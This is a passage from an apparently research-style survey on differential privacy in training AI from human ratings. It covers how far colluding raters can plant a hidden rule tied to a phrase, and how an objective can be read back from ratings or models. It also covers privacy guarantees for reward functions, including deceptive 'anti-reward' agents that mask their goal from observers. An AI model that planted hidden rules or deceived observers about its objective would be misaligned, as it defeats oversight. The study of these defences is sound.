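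Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. Chen and colleagues prove that the cap does little harm when gradients are spread symmetrically around their average, and find that gradients on two real datasets soon became nearly symmetric. But *DP-SGD with weight clipping* (2023) reports that on two other datasets the error due to the cap grew during training, and the model settled away from the true optimum. Song and colleagues show that for simple models the cap amounts to training on a different objective that gives less weight to extreme errors. That can be harmless if the cap is high enough, but the noise grows in proportion to the cap, so reducing the bias means adding noise.

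Some methods try to reduce this trade-off. Knolle and colleagues penalise long gradients during training so that fewer of them reach the cap. On a standard set of small images at ε = 1, this raised accuracy only from 60.9% to 61.4%. On a harder set at ε = 10, accuracy rose from 15% to 21% in a single run. Another method, DPSGD-Global-Adapt, shrinks all gradients by the same factor instead of shortening only the long ones. Demelius and colleagues found that it seldom did harm but didn't reliably make results fairer.

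### What a few malicious raters can plant

A cap on unusual ratings also limits how much people can shift the estimate by submitting such ratings in bad faith. In the example with three numbers, replacing the 9 with 9,000 would move the ordinary average to 2,998, but the capped estimate would stay at −2.5.

The formal guarantee also limits malicious raters. If three raters collude and each has a guarantee of ε = 0.1, they can raise the probability of any outcome they want by a factor of at most e^0.3, or about 1.35, leaving δ aside. An outcome with a one in 1,000 chance would still have less than a one in 700 chance. For 200 colluders, the limit is e^20, or about 485 million, which is too large to offer any protection.

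This defence works only if the privacy unit covers everything one attacker contributes. If the guarantee applies to each comparison, a malicious rater with 50 comparisons has 50 separately capped contributions, and someone with several accounts can evade even a rater-level limit. An attack is also easier if the planted rule depends on a phrase that no honest rater sees, because no honest ratings counteract the rule and the attackers only have to overcome the noise.

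The cap and the noise limit three saboteurs to the same small influence on the model as three cardiologists who have noticed a dangerous mistake that everyone else missed. A developer who wants the cardiologists' advice has to get it outside the private training process, and could then, for example, add it to the instructions that all the raters follow.

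## Can the objective be read back out of a privately trained system?

If noise keeps the ambulance rule out of the medical system, nobody can recover it from the system. The preference for seeing a doctor is common enough that the system learns it despite the noise, but someone who wants to know the objective still has to put what the system learned into words. Cho and Sun's reward model was a list of 2,049 weights, and nobody could tell from reading them whether it favoured doctors, long answers or refusals.

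How hard it is to recover the objective depends on what the observer has. Someone with the ratings, or a noisy copy of them, can look for rules that explain the raters' choices. A rival company probably has only the finished model and must infer the objective from its behaviour. Anyone who can query the model can also ask it about its training, and its answer is sometimes right.

### Turning ratings into written rules

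Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, compress a set of comparisons into a short list of principles. In constitutional AI, a language model judges responses according to written principles. Their method runs this in reverse:

1. Show a language model one comparison at a time, including which response won, and ask for rules that would explain the choice.
2. Group the rules that have similar meanings.
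3. Keep one rule from each group, picked at random.
4. Have a language model apply each remaining rule to the comparisons, and count how often it picks the response that the rater chose.
5. Keep the rules with the most correct picks after subtracting the wrong ones, and drop any that rarely apply.

Language models already share most people's tastes, so a rule such as "prefer the helpful answer" would barely change their judgements. Findeis and colleagues therefore ran a harder test. They reversed every label in a set of human comparisons, extracted rules from the reversed labels, and checked whether those rules could make GPT-4o judge against its own preferences. Without rules, GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed labels. With rules extracted from only 65 comparisons, it agreed with 66% of the labels on pairs not used to extract them. When they repeated the test with 324 comparisons, agreement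 rose from 34% to 61%.

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) convert each response in a pair into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtract one list from the other. A small network called a sparse autoencoder learns to describe these differences with 32 features, of which about four apply to any one pair. A language model looks at pairs where a feature is strong and gives it a name, typically something like "uses emojis". Movva and colleagues use the raters' choices only in the last step, when they estimate how much each feature changes a response's chance of winning, controlling for its length.

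The named features predicted raters' choices with an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a conventional reward model and 0.5 for guessing. A short list of readable features therefore achieved about two-thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing. Some raters also explained their choices in writing, and the method did not use these explanations. About 60% of them matched at least one of the four features active in the pair being judged, compared with 33% for four inactive features chosen at random.

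Some of the results resemble rating instructions. In HH-RLHF, a dataset used in several of the private training experiments, complying with a violent or illegal request lowered a response's win rate by 14 percentage points. Among users of LMArena, a public site for comparing models, refusing a request lowered it by 31 points.

### What flipping the labels changes

Reversing every label in the first experiment did not test privacy, because anyone who knows about the reversal can undo it. Randomised response at ε = 1 reverses 27% of the labels without revealing which ones. Neither paper seems to test this kind of random reversal, but its effect on each step is fairly easy to work out.

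Proposing rules would still work with almost any amount of label flipping. Even if half the labels were false, the language model would still suggest the right rule from the other half, along with many suggestions of its opposite. Grouping the rules doesn't use the labels directly, but it could still cause trouble if "prefer the answer that recommends a doctor" and "avoid the answer that recommends a doctor" landed in the same group because of their similar wording. The random pick from that group might then keep the wrong rule.

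The noise does the most damage when the rules are tested. A rule that matches 70% of the raters' true choices would match only about 59% of the flipped labels on average. With 65 comparisons, about one useless rule in 15 would match at least 59% of the flipped labels by luck, while fewer than one in 1,000 would match 70% of the original labels. Findeis and colleagues found that testing and filtering mattered most even without noise, since removing them made the results worse on every dataset.

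More comparisons solve this problem. In the medical project, the doctor rule would match 66% of the 50,000 labels after flipping at ε = 1, while useless rules would rarely differ from 50% by more than half a percentage point. Flipping shrinks every rule's average lead over 50% by the same proportion, so with enough data the best rules stay at the top of the list.

If the developer instead split a total ε of 1 across each rater's 50 labels, the doctor rule would match about 50.35% of the labels. Someone who tested only that rule would still get its direction right about 94% of the time. But Findeis and colleagues generated 400 candidate rules in one experiment, and about 24 useless rules in a list that long would match the labels just as well. An observer would therefore struggle to find the objective without already having a good guess to test.

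No amount of flipping would change Movva and colleagues' features, because the features come from the responses alone. An observer would still learn that the paired answers tend to differ in whether they recommend a doctor. Only the last step, which estimates the direction and size of each preference, would become noisier. In a collection of 100,000 comparisons, the estimated effect of a feature that appeared in 9% of pairs would have a standard error of about 1 point before flipping and 2.3 points after, at ε = 1. The 14-point penalty for helping with illegal requests would remain obvious, but a 3-point preference could easily go undetected.

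Because extracting rules from randomised labels is post-processing, the guarantee doesn't count it as a leak.

The guarantee does largely protect an individual rater's taste from the same methods. Findeis and colleagues also extracted separate rules for two users of a public comparison site, with just 9 and 12 choices. Each set of rules fitted its own user's choices better than the other's, but with so few choices, they had to test the rules on the same data that produced them. With noise added at ε = 1 per label, 12 choices would contain about as much information as two or three unaltered ones, so most of the evidence about that user's taste would be lost.

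### Working backwards from the model

A rival who suspects that the medical system favours doctors can ask it a few hundred questions and count how often it recommends them. If the model the developer started from is available, the rival should ask it the same questions, because it may already have recommended doctors. It is harder to discover an objective that nobody suspects.

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer a reward from the behaviour that it produced. Someone who knows each response's probability before and after training can work backwards from the exact solution for the policy to get the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt:

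r(a) − r(b) = (1/η) · [ln(new probability of a / old probability of a) − ln(new probability of b / old probability of b)]

If training at η = 1 tripled the probability of the doctor answer and halved that of the home-treatment answer, the doctor answer's reward was higher by ln 6, or about 1.8 points. Real training only approximates the exact solution. Many companies also don't publish these probabilities, so an outsider often has to work from samples of text.

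Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tried to recover a reward from two small language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They first used a known reward to train the models to avoid toxic language. They then fitted a new reward that scored non-toxic text above toxic text, treating the non-toxic text as examples of what the models wrote after training and the toxic text as examples of what they wrote before. The recovered rewards classified sentences as toxic or non-toxic with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger one.

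A recovered reward could also train another model. Training the original small model with it lowered the probability of toxic output from 12.4% to 6.2%, close to the 6.7% reached with the true reward. In the larger model, both rewards had only a small effect.

The experiment is better evidence that an observer can measure a suspected objective than that they can discover an unknown one. Joselowitz and colleagues chose toxicity in advance and sorted their examples by it, so some of the accuracy may come from the sorting rather than from the trained model. But the original training clearly mattered, because when it had gone badly, the reward recovered from the smaller model was 50% accurate, no better than guessing.

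None of these models was trained with differential privacy, though researchers have tried to reconstruct rewards from privately trained agents in simple grid worlds. If a developer trains a language model using a private reward model, an observer can probably recover, at best, that reward model's reward, including the noise. If the noise has made the reward useless, as it seems to have done in the summarisation experiment at ε = 3, what the observer recovers will probably be useless too.

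### Guessing what the training data looked like

Property inference aims to discover a fact about the training data as a whole, such as the share of women in the photographs behind a smile detector. *Formalizing Distribution Inference Risks* (2021) defines the target as the distribution that produced the data instead of the particular dataset. In the medical project, that distribution is P_θ, the pattern of ratings that the instructions produce. *Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks* (2021) concludes that differential privacy does not reduce this risk.

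Suri, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Dissecting Distribution Inference*, tested that conclusion on small networks that predicted people's income from census data. Their attacker tries to tell whether women made up half of the training records or a different share. The attacker trains a set of models on data with each share, then checks which set's predictions are closer to the target model's. Without differential privacy, this attack was correct 82.5% of the time on average.

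The attack became less accurate when the target model's developer used DP-SGD, partly because the attacker's own models were trained without noise and so made a poor comparison. When the attacker trained with the same noise, accuracy rose to 86.4% at ε = 1 and 91.5% at ε = 0.12, higher than without privacy. Attackers can often copy the settings because organisations that release private models tend to publish them, as Google did for VaultGemma.

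As a second measure, Suri and colleagues calculated how many records an attacker would need to draw directly from the training distribution to guess as accurately as the attack did. This number was 4.2 without privacy, 2.9 at ε = 1 and 4.8 at ε = 0.12. The two measures give conflicting results at ε = 1, so the experiment is weak evidence that private training makes the attack easier. But it suggests that a small ε is not a reliable defence, at least for a simple model trained on one set of census data.

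Noise reduced leakage in some tests but also made the models less accurate. Flipping 40% of the labels (for yes-or-no labels, this is randomised response at ε = 0.4) made the census attack less accurate and lowered the model's own accuracy by about three points. Extreme shares of women remained easy to detect. On a set of celebrity photographs, the same amount of flipping left the classifier only slightly better than guessing. Suri and colleagues conclude that noise reduced leakage mainly by preventing the models from learning the distribution well.

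Rebalancing the data worked much better. When the developer discarded records until men and women were equally common, the accuracy of the attack on the census model fell below 57%. The developer has to know which fact to hide, and the defence suits facts that the model doesn't need. The medical project could use it to hide the share of nurses among its raters. But if the developer discarded comparisons until the doctor answer won exactly half of them, the system would no longer learn to recommend doctors.

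An attacker could use this method to infer the objective by collecting one set of ratings under the doctor instructions and another under the home-treatment instructions, then training a reward model on each. It should be easier to tell which model the target resembles than to infer the share of women, because the objective directly determines the scores.

### Asking the model itself

The observer may not need any of these tools if the model can describe what it has learned. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tests whether language models can state a fact that no single training document contains. In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances between known cities and an unknown one, labelled with a code such as "City 50337". They used only known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away and added small errors to the distances. When asked to name the unknown city, the models were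 right 56% of the time on average, and they could often answer questions about its local food too.

Their coin experiment is closer to preference data, because each training example was a single random outcome. Fine-tuned models had to tell a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time. Even an ideal statistician needs at least 122 flips to do this with 90% confidence. The models often stated the wrong probability, but models trained on the 80% coin gave more weight to "0.8" than models trained on the 70% coin. The researchers used this difference to correctly identify the coin for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models.

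Random errors in the data are therefore not a barrier in themselves. If each flip also went through randomised response at ε = 1, the ideal statistician would need about 730 flips instead of 122, still far fewer than the medical project's 50,000 comparisons. But the researchers warn that the ability is unreliable. Their models struggled with more complicated functions, and a developer's objective is usually harder to summarise than the bias of a coin.

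In later work, models come closer to describing their own objectives. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) summarises a 2025 study in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to behave in particular ways without describing the behaviour in the training data. A model trained on examples of insecure code could state, "The code I write is insecure". In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found that a very small change, a rank-1 adapter, is enough to produce this ability. A rank-1 adapter is the smallest version of a standard method that trains a few added parameters and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. The ability was specific to each task, so a model that correctly describes one learned behaviour may be unable to describe another.

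These experiments do not appear to have used differentially private training. *Connecting the Dots* mainly used OpenAI's fine-tuning service and does not mention privacy noise. It is therefore an untested inference that a privately trained model could state its objective. The inference is plausible for a widely shared preference, partly because DP-SGD adds less total noise when fewer parameters are trained, and a rank-1 adapter has very few. But the noise could leave a preference detectable in the model's choices and still prevent the model from describing it.

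A reply such as "I was trained to recommend doctors" is also uncertain evidence of the objective, because the model may have learned that medical chatbots recommend doctors before anyone rated its answers.

### Several objectives fit the same behaviour

Even someone with perfect access to the ratings or the model couldn't recover the whole objective, with or without differential privacy. Raters compare answers to the same prompt, so their choices can't show whether the developer cares more about medical questions than about recipes. The formula for recovering a reward also requires η. Without it, a mild preference that the developer trained hard looks the same as a strong one that the developer trained gently.

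Joselowitz and colleagues saved a version of the recovered reward after each of 60 rounds of fitting. Eight versions classified toxic text about equally well, but some penalised toxic sentences heavily while others mostly rewarded harmless ones. They regard this variety as a strength because it lets a practitioner choose among plausible rewards. That makes sense for training another model, but it doesn't help an observer who wants to know which reward the developer used. Findeis and colleagues likewise warn that several lists of principles may fit the same ratings equally well, and that the raters may not have had any of them in mind.

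Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, give a simple example of the difficulty. A student who chooses Brown University over Penn State probably likes small classes, but the choice is equally consistent with liking names that come early in the alphabet. People use common sense to rule out the second explanation, but the standard preference model has none. Wojtowicz and colleagues add some common sense by asking a language model for plausible reasons behind choices and steering the preference model towards them. In two experiments with about 450 people each, this improved predictions of choices the model hadn't seen.

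This approach should help an observer if the developer's objective is ordinary, but it could mislead them if the objective is strange or deliberately disguised. For example, if raters followed an instruction to favour a certain company's drugs, a list of sensible medical reasons might include "recommends effective treatment" and omit the company.

An observer can narrow down the possible objectives by testing the model on cases where they conflict. If every answer in the training data that recommended a doctor was also polite, the observer could ask the model to choose between a rude answer that recommends a doctor and a polite one that doesn't. The result would show which quality the model had learned to favour, though the developer might have meant the other one. Models can also generalise from their training in ways nobody intended. Wojtowicz and colleagues cite a model that learned to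 write insecure code and then behaved maliciously in conversations unrelated to code.

The noise from private training obscures how strong each preference is, so more objectives fit what an observer sees. With 1,000 answers randomised at ε = 1, for example, an observer can't reliably tell a 55% preference from a 60% one. With more raters, the observer could tell those apart, but still couldn't tell whether the developer wants people to see a doctor for the sake of their health or to protect itself from lawsuits, if it would have given the same instructions for either reason.

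## Could a privacy guarantee protect the objective itself?

Every guarantee so far has protected raters or their data, which leaves the objective intact because no single rater determines it. A developer who wanted to hide the objective could make the reward function the protected unit instead. Neighbouring inputs would then be two similar reward functions, and the finished system would have to behave almost the same whichever one the developer used.

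Several researchers have proposed privacy guarantees for the objective itself, mostly for robots and software agents whose developers write the reward function without using raters. Such a guarantee can hide the exact numbers in a reward function, but it is much harder to hide the system's purpose, because a system that behaves the same way under two opposite objectives must be failing at one of them.

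### Neighbouring reward functions

Wang and Hegde (2019), in *Privacy-preserving Q-Learning with Functional Noise in Continuous Spaces*, protect the reward function of an agent trained by Q-learning. Q-learning estimates how much reward the agent can expect after taking each action in each situation, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. Anyone who can query these estimates can infer a lot about the reward function, so Wang and Hegde add noise to the estimates at every training update. The noise is a random curve that covers all situations at once, so the privacy guarantee also holds for queries about situations the agent never met in training. In a small experiment at ε = 0.45, two other private methods needed so much noise that they learned nothing, while Wang and Hegde's method did much better.

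Wang and Hegde count two reward functions as neighbours if they differ by at most 1 in every situation, so the protection depends on the scale of the rewards. If rewards run from 0 to 1, any two reward functions are neighbours, and the guarantee covers the whole objective. If they run from 0 to 100, two reward functions can be 100 steps apart, and by the same chain argument as for groups of raters, the guarantee between them weakens from ε to 100ε. Multiplying every reward by 100 doesn't change which actions are best, so two developers with the same objective and the same stated ε can have very different protection.

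Benvenuti, Hawkins and colleagues use a narrower definition in *Differentially Private Reward Functions in Policy Synthesis for Markov Decision Processes* (2023). They write the reward function as a table with one entry for each combination of situation and action. Two tables are neighbours if they differ in a single entry by no more than a fixed amount. In their preferred method, each agent adds Gaussian noise to its own table and sends the result to a planner, which calculates the best policy for the noisy rewards. Because the planner never uses the original tables, the policy and everything the agents do with it count as post-processing.

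The experiment used a four-by-four grid where two agents earn a reward when both stand on a goal square and lose a point for anything else. At ε = 0.1, noise reduced the agents' expected total reward by 108%, to below zero, when the goal was worth 5 points. The same noise reduced it by only 1.5% when the goal was worth 50 points. With the weaker privacy guarantee of ε = 1.3, the reduction was only about 5% even for the 5-point goal.

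Benvenuti and colleagues therefore advise designers to leave a wide gap between the goal's value and that of every other square, so that the noise is unlikely to change which square is best. But the same gap helps an observer, because if the agents still walk to the same square, anyone watching can see which one it is, even though the noise hides whether it was worth 50 points or 45.

Another of their examples temporarily hides the goal itself. A private policy selects intermediate points for a high-speed vehicle heading to a target, while an observer tries to predict the vehicle's destination from its movements. Without privacy, the observer located the target when the vehicle was 101.5 km away. At ε = 0.2, the vehicle got 54 km closer on average before the observer located the target. The vehicle switches to a direct course once it is within 80 km so that it can reach the target.

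### Testing the protection

*How Private Is Your RL Policy?* (Prakash, Paruchuri and colleagues, 2021) tested whether private training protects a reward function in practice by attacking privately trained agents with inverse reinforcement learning. The agents played FrozenLake, a simple game in which an agent crosses a grid of ice to reach a goal and sometimes slips in a direction it didn't choose. The experiment covered 24 maps, eight private algorithms and nine privacy settings, from ε = 0.1 to no privacy, with ten repeats of each combination, for a total of 17,280 runs.

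The attacker knew the rules of the map and the agent's policy, and looked for a reward function under which that policy was better than any other by a wide margin. Many reward functions fit, so the attacker took the one with the smallest total size. Prakash and colleagues then compared this choice with the true reward in four ways, including counting the squares where the sign was wrong.

Prakash and colleagues found no clear trend in the accuracy of the reconstructions as ε fell, for any algorithm on any of the four measures, even when they compared the strictest setting with no privacy. If the noise protected the reward, the reconstructions should have become less accurate. They concluded that existing methods protect the policy but leave a "considerable gap" in protecting the reward.

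The amounts of noise make this conclusion hard to accept. For the seven algorithms that used neural networks, the stated noise had a standard deviation of 94,229 at ε = 0.1 but 150 at ε = 0.105. The jump probably comes from the software that converts noise into a value of ε. Prakash and colleagues couldn't obtain any positive ε below 0.1, and near such a limit, an enormous amount of extra noise barely changes the reported ε.

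Most of these algorithms used DP-SGD or a variant, with five capped gradients per batch. If the cap is 1, five gradients in perfect agreement push the model by 5 at each step. With noise of 94,229, that push would take more than 300 million steps to stand out. A policy trained this way contains practically no information about the reward. If the attack was equally accurate against policies trained without noise, it probably extracted very little information from those policies too.

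The agents' scores support the same conclusion. Training with that much noise should produce agents that move almost at random, yet Prakash and colleagues describe the performance of almost all the algorithms as comparable. Only Wang and Hegde's method did much worse. Skill may not affect scores very much on these maps, or the agents may have learned little even without noise.

The repeated runs are also suspicious because their results barely differ. In the examples that Prakash and colleagues plotted at ε = 0.5, the variance of the reconstructed reward across runs was around 10^(−19), effectively zero, and they saw similar results in most other cases. Fresh noise in each run should have produced different policies and different reconstructions. The team fixed the random seed so that others could reproduce the work, which may mean that every run used the same noise. Otherwise, the attack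 may have produced nearly the same reconstruction regardless of the policy.

On some maps, the attack on value iteration, a planning method without a neural network, did recover a bar of obstacles or blocks of valuable squares. Rewards were easier to recover from value iteration than from the other two families of algorithms. The experiment therefore suggests that the choice of algorithm matters, but it is weak evidence about the effect of ε.

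In a later study, *Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions in MDPs through Deception*, Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) tested Wang and Hegde's method against a stronger attack, giving the observer an exact record of how often an agent visited each situation. The correlation between the recovered reward and the true one was 0.31 in randomly generated environments, 0.11 in FrozenLake and 0.09 in a game with four rooms. A perfect reconstruction would score 1, so the noise hid most of the reward. But Chirra and colleagues didn't vary ε systematically. They support the claim that ε makes no difference by citing the earlier experiment, which shares an author with theirs. Nobody appears to have repeated that experiment with a better attack.

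Chirra and colleagues also object to the definition itself. Two reward functions can differ slightly in their numbers and still rank every possible policy in the same order. Making neighbouring functions indistinguishable does not hide their shared ranking, and an observer who learns that ranking knows what the agent is trying to do.

They also study a way to try to protect a reward without differential privacy, which is to make the agent as unpredictable as possible while it still earns some minimum reward. They prove that an observer who knows exactly how such an agent behaves can recover a reward function that ranks all policies correctly. This holds for any minimum above what purely random behaviour would earn, because the randomness only rescales the reward, much as η does in the formula for a language model's policy. In their tests, an observer needed only ten recorded runs to find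 a policy almost as good as the best one.

Their alternative is deception, in which the agent pursues an "anti-reward" that is higher in places the best policy would avoid, but must still earn a set minimum of the true reward. The better of two versions reduced the correlations to 0.30, 0.05 and 0.03, slightly lower than those for Wang and Hegde's method. It also withstood two simple attacks by observers who knew about the deception, but it offers no guarantee against cleverer ones. In the medical project, such deception would mean sometimes advising people to treat themselves at home when the developer wants them to see a doctor.

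### The limit on a hidden objective

Differential privacy can hide an objective from every observer, however clever, but it makes the system less competent. To see how much less, suppose the observer knows the possible reward functions but not which one the developer used, as *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (2021) assumes. In the medical project, the possibilities are the doctor instructions and the home-treatment instructions. Take a question on which they require opposite answers.

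Let ε′ be the guarantee between these two objectives, after adding up any steps between them, and let δ be zero. Suppose the system gives the answer that its developer wants with probability s, whichever objective the developer has. Under the doctor instructions, it recommends a doctor with probability s. Under the home-treatment instructions, it does so with probability 1 − s. The guarantee says that the first probability can be at most e^(ε′) times the second:

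s ≤ e^(ε′) · (1 − s), and therefore s ≤ 1 / (1 + e^(−ε′))

The system can be right at most 52% of the time at ε′ = 0.1, 73% at ε′ = 1 and 95% at ε′ = 3, compared with 50% by guessing. The same formula applies to randomised response, where ε limits how often a rater can tell the truth.

A system can favour one objective over the other, but its average success rate across the two must stay below the same limit. For example, a system that always recommends a doctor is right every time under one set of instructions and never under the other.

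The limit is lower if there are more possibilities. Suppose the developer wants the system to recommend the drugs of one company out of ten, and the guarantee hides which one. If the system names the right company with probability s, it must name each of the other nine with probability at least s · e^(−ε′), and all ten probabilities can add up to no more than 1. So with m companies

s ≤ 1 / (1 + (m − 1) · e^(−ε′))

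With ten companies, the system can be right at most 23% of the time at ε′ = 1 and 69% at ε′ = 3.

These figures assume that the observer sees one answer, but a public system gives many. If each answer has its own guarantee of ε′ = 1 and is right 73% of the time, an observer who collects 11 independent answers and takes the majority answer will identify the objective 95% of the time. To keep ε′ = 1 for the whole model, the developer has to make the errors occur together. One way is to toss a weighted coin before training and, with a probability of 27%, train the system on the opposite objective. The developer would then have a 27% chance of releasing a system that consistently tells people not to see a doctor.

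The limit also explains why the 50-point goal survived the noise on Benvenuti's grid, because a larger reward weakens the protection of the goal. For one agent, suppose neighbouring tables differ in one entry by at most 2. Moving the goal to another square changes two entries. If the goal is worth 5, each entry changes by 6 points, so the move takes six steps. If it is worth 50, each changes by 51 points, so the move takes 52 steps. At ε = 0.1 per step, and ignoring δ, ε′ is 0.6 for the smaller goal and 5.2 for the larger one. An agent choosing between the two squares could therefore be right at most 65% of the time with the smaller goal and 99% with the larger one.

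A guarantee for individual raters also implies a limit of this kind through group privacy, but for 1,000 raters at ε = 1 the limit is too close to 100% to matter.

None of this affects questions to which both objectives require the same answer. If the doctor and home-treatment instructions require the same answer to 90% of questions, a system with ε′ = 1 could answer all of those correctly and 73% of the rest, or about 97% overall. If two objectives always require the same behaviour, the developer can hide which one it chose without making the system less accurate.

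### Hiding facts that the system doesn't need

A developer may have other secrets, such as the mix of nationalities among its raters. Rater-level privacy doesn't hide this mix either, but the system doesn't need to reveal it, so a privacy definition that protects facts about a whole dataset could hide it with an acceptable loss of accuracy.

The most general such definition is Pufferfish privacy, which *Privacy Preserving Reinforcement Learning for Population Processes* (2024) credits to a 2014 paper by Kifer and Machanavajjhala, who had earlier proved the no-free-lunch theorem. A developer who uses it has to specify

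- a set of secrets, which are possible facts about the data,
- the pairs of secrets that an observer must not be able to tell apart, and
- a set of probability distributions that could have produced the data.

*Composition for Pufferfish Privacy* (2026) describes these distributions as beliefs that an attacker might use to make inferences. For every distribution θ in the set and every pair of secrets s₁ and s₂ that are possible under it, the mechanism M must satisfy

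P(M(D) ∈ E | s₁, θ) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D) ∈ E | s₂, θ) + δ

This is the usual inequality, except that it compares two facts about the data instead of two neighbouring datasets.

Suppose the medical project's 1,000 raters are either 70% Canadian and 30% Australian or the other way round, and the developer wants to hide which. Canadians choose the doctor answer 86% of the time and Australians 84%. The doctor answer is then expected to win 85.4% of comparisons with the mostly Canadian panel and 84.6% with the mostly Australian one. To hide this difference of 0.8 percentage points at ε = 1, the developer needs Laplace noise with a scale of about 0.8 points. That is eight times the scale needed to protect a single rater, but anyone can still see that the raters strongly prefer the doctor answer.

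If the developer wants to protect the objective instead, it has to add enough noise to hide the difference between 85% and 15%. The noise scale rises to 70 points, and the published figure falls on the correct side of 50% only 70% of the time, just within the 73% limit.

The nationality guarantee depends on the assumption about how Canadians and Australians rate. If Canadians actually choose the doctor answer 90% of the time and Australians 80%, the two panels differ by 4 points, and the same noise provides only ε = 5. A reward model could also reveal nationality in ways the developer hasn't considered, for example by scoring "tyre" above "tire". Ordinary differential privacy requires no such assumptions about the data.

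Pufferfish guarantees also don't always compose the way ordinary differential privacy guarantees do. Suppose a developer checks whether most of its raters are Canadian and whether most are women, then announces only whether the two answers are the same. If an observer thinks the panel is equally likely to have a majority of women or not, regardless of nationality, the announcement reveals nothing about whether most raters are Canadian. Announcing whether most raters are women also reveals nothing about this on its own, but the two announcements together reveal whether most raters are Canadian.

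Zhang, Ohrimenko and Cummings (2020), in *Attribute Privacy*, adapt Pufferfish to secrets like the raters' nationalities. Their dataset attribute privacy protects facts about the data itself. For example, a hospital might be willing to reveal how common a disease is in general but not how many of its own patients have it. Distributional attribute privacy protects facts about the population the data came from. A company might want to hide which demographic group it targets, because this would reveal its marketing strategy. Deleting the sensitive column isn't enough in either case, because other columns may be correlated with it. *Making Sense of Private Advertising* (2025) points out that the summary of the column that needs protecting depends on the use.

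One general method for adding noise measures how far the distribution of results shifts when one secret is true instead of another, and scales the noise to the largest shift. Zhang, Ohrimenko and Cummings explain that this can require an exponential number of comparisons, so they propose faster methods for special cases. For facts about the dataset, their method handles results such as averages when the data follow a bell-shaped Gaussian distribution or can be approximated by one. For facts about the population, they need a map of which attributes influence which others, and they add noise in proportion to the sensitive attribute's influence. A reward model with thousands of weights is a much harder case than an average.

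Distribution privacy requires a mechanism's outputs to be nearly the same for two distributions that could have produced the data. If the two distributions are the ratings under opposite instructions, this is the ε′ guarantee, so the same limit on competence applies. Summary-statistic privacy caps the chance that an observer can guess a number, such as an average, to within a chosen tolerance.

| Definition | Secret | Main assumption | Cost |
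|---|---|---|---|
| Pufferfish | Any fact in a chosen pair | The listed distributions include the observer's beliefs | Noise grows with the secret's effect on the output; the general method can be too slow to run |
| Dataset attribute privacy | A fact about the collected data, such as this panel's nationalities | Records are independent, and the developer can model how attributes are correlated | Less accurate results; the fast method covers simple statistics |
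| Distributional attribute privacy | A fact about the population, such as whom the developer set out to recruit | The developer knows which attributes influence which | Noise grows with the secret attribute's influence |
| Distribution privacy | Which of two distributions produced the data | The developer has listed the possible distributions | Noise grows with the difference between them |
| Summary-statistic privacy | A number that describes the distribution | The distribution belongs to a known family | The released data differ from the real data |

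Companies that share business data face a similar problem. In *Exploring the Limits of Differential Privacy*, Clark, Garfinkel and claffy imagine 100 firms that each report what fraction of their computers have the latest security update. A trusted organisation adds enough noise to the average to give each firm a guarantee of ε = 1 and publishes the result. The published figure is within 3 percentage points of the true average 95% of the time.

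If the true average is 50%, readers learn little about any particular firm from the figure, since half the firms might have updated everything and the others nothing. But if the true average is zero, no firm has updated anything, and the noisy figure makes it clear that the whole group has done badly. Clark and colleagues note that differential privacy isn't designed to prevent this harm, just as it isn't designed to keep the smoker's premiums down. They also worry that firms will refuse to contribute if they expect such results.

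The organisation could add more noise when the average is embarrassingly low, but it would have to disclose the extra noise, which would reveal that the average is low. Clark and colleagues suggest that it instead publish only the number of firms that have updated more than half of their computers, which reveals less. Even if that number is zero, any firm could claim to have updated 49%.

A developer could hide the nationalities of its raters in the same way, by publishing nothing that depends much on them. But publishing coarser figures wouldn't help it hide the objective. If the medical project published only which answer won most of the comparisons, a rival would still learn that its raters preferred the answer that recommends a doctor.
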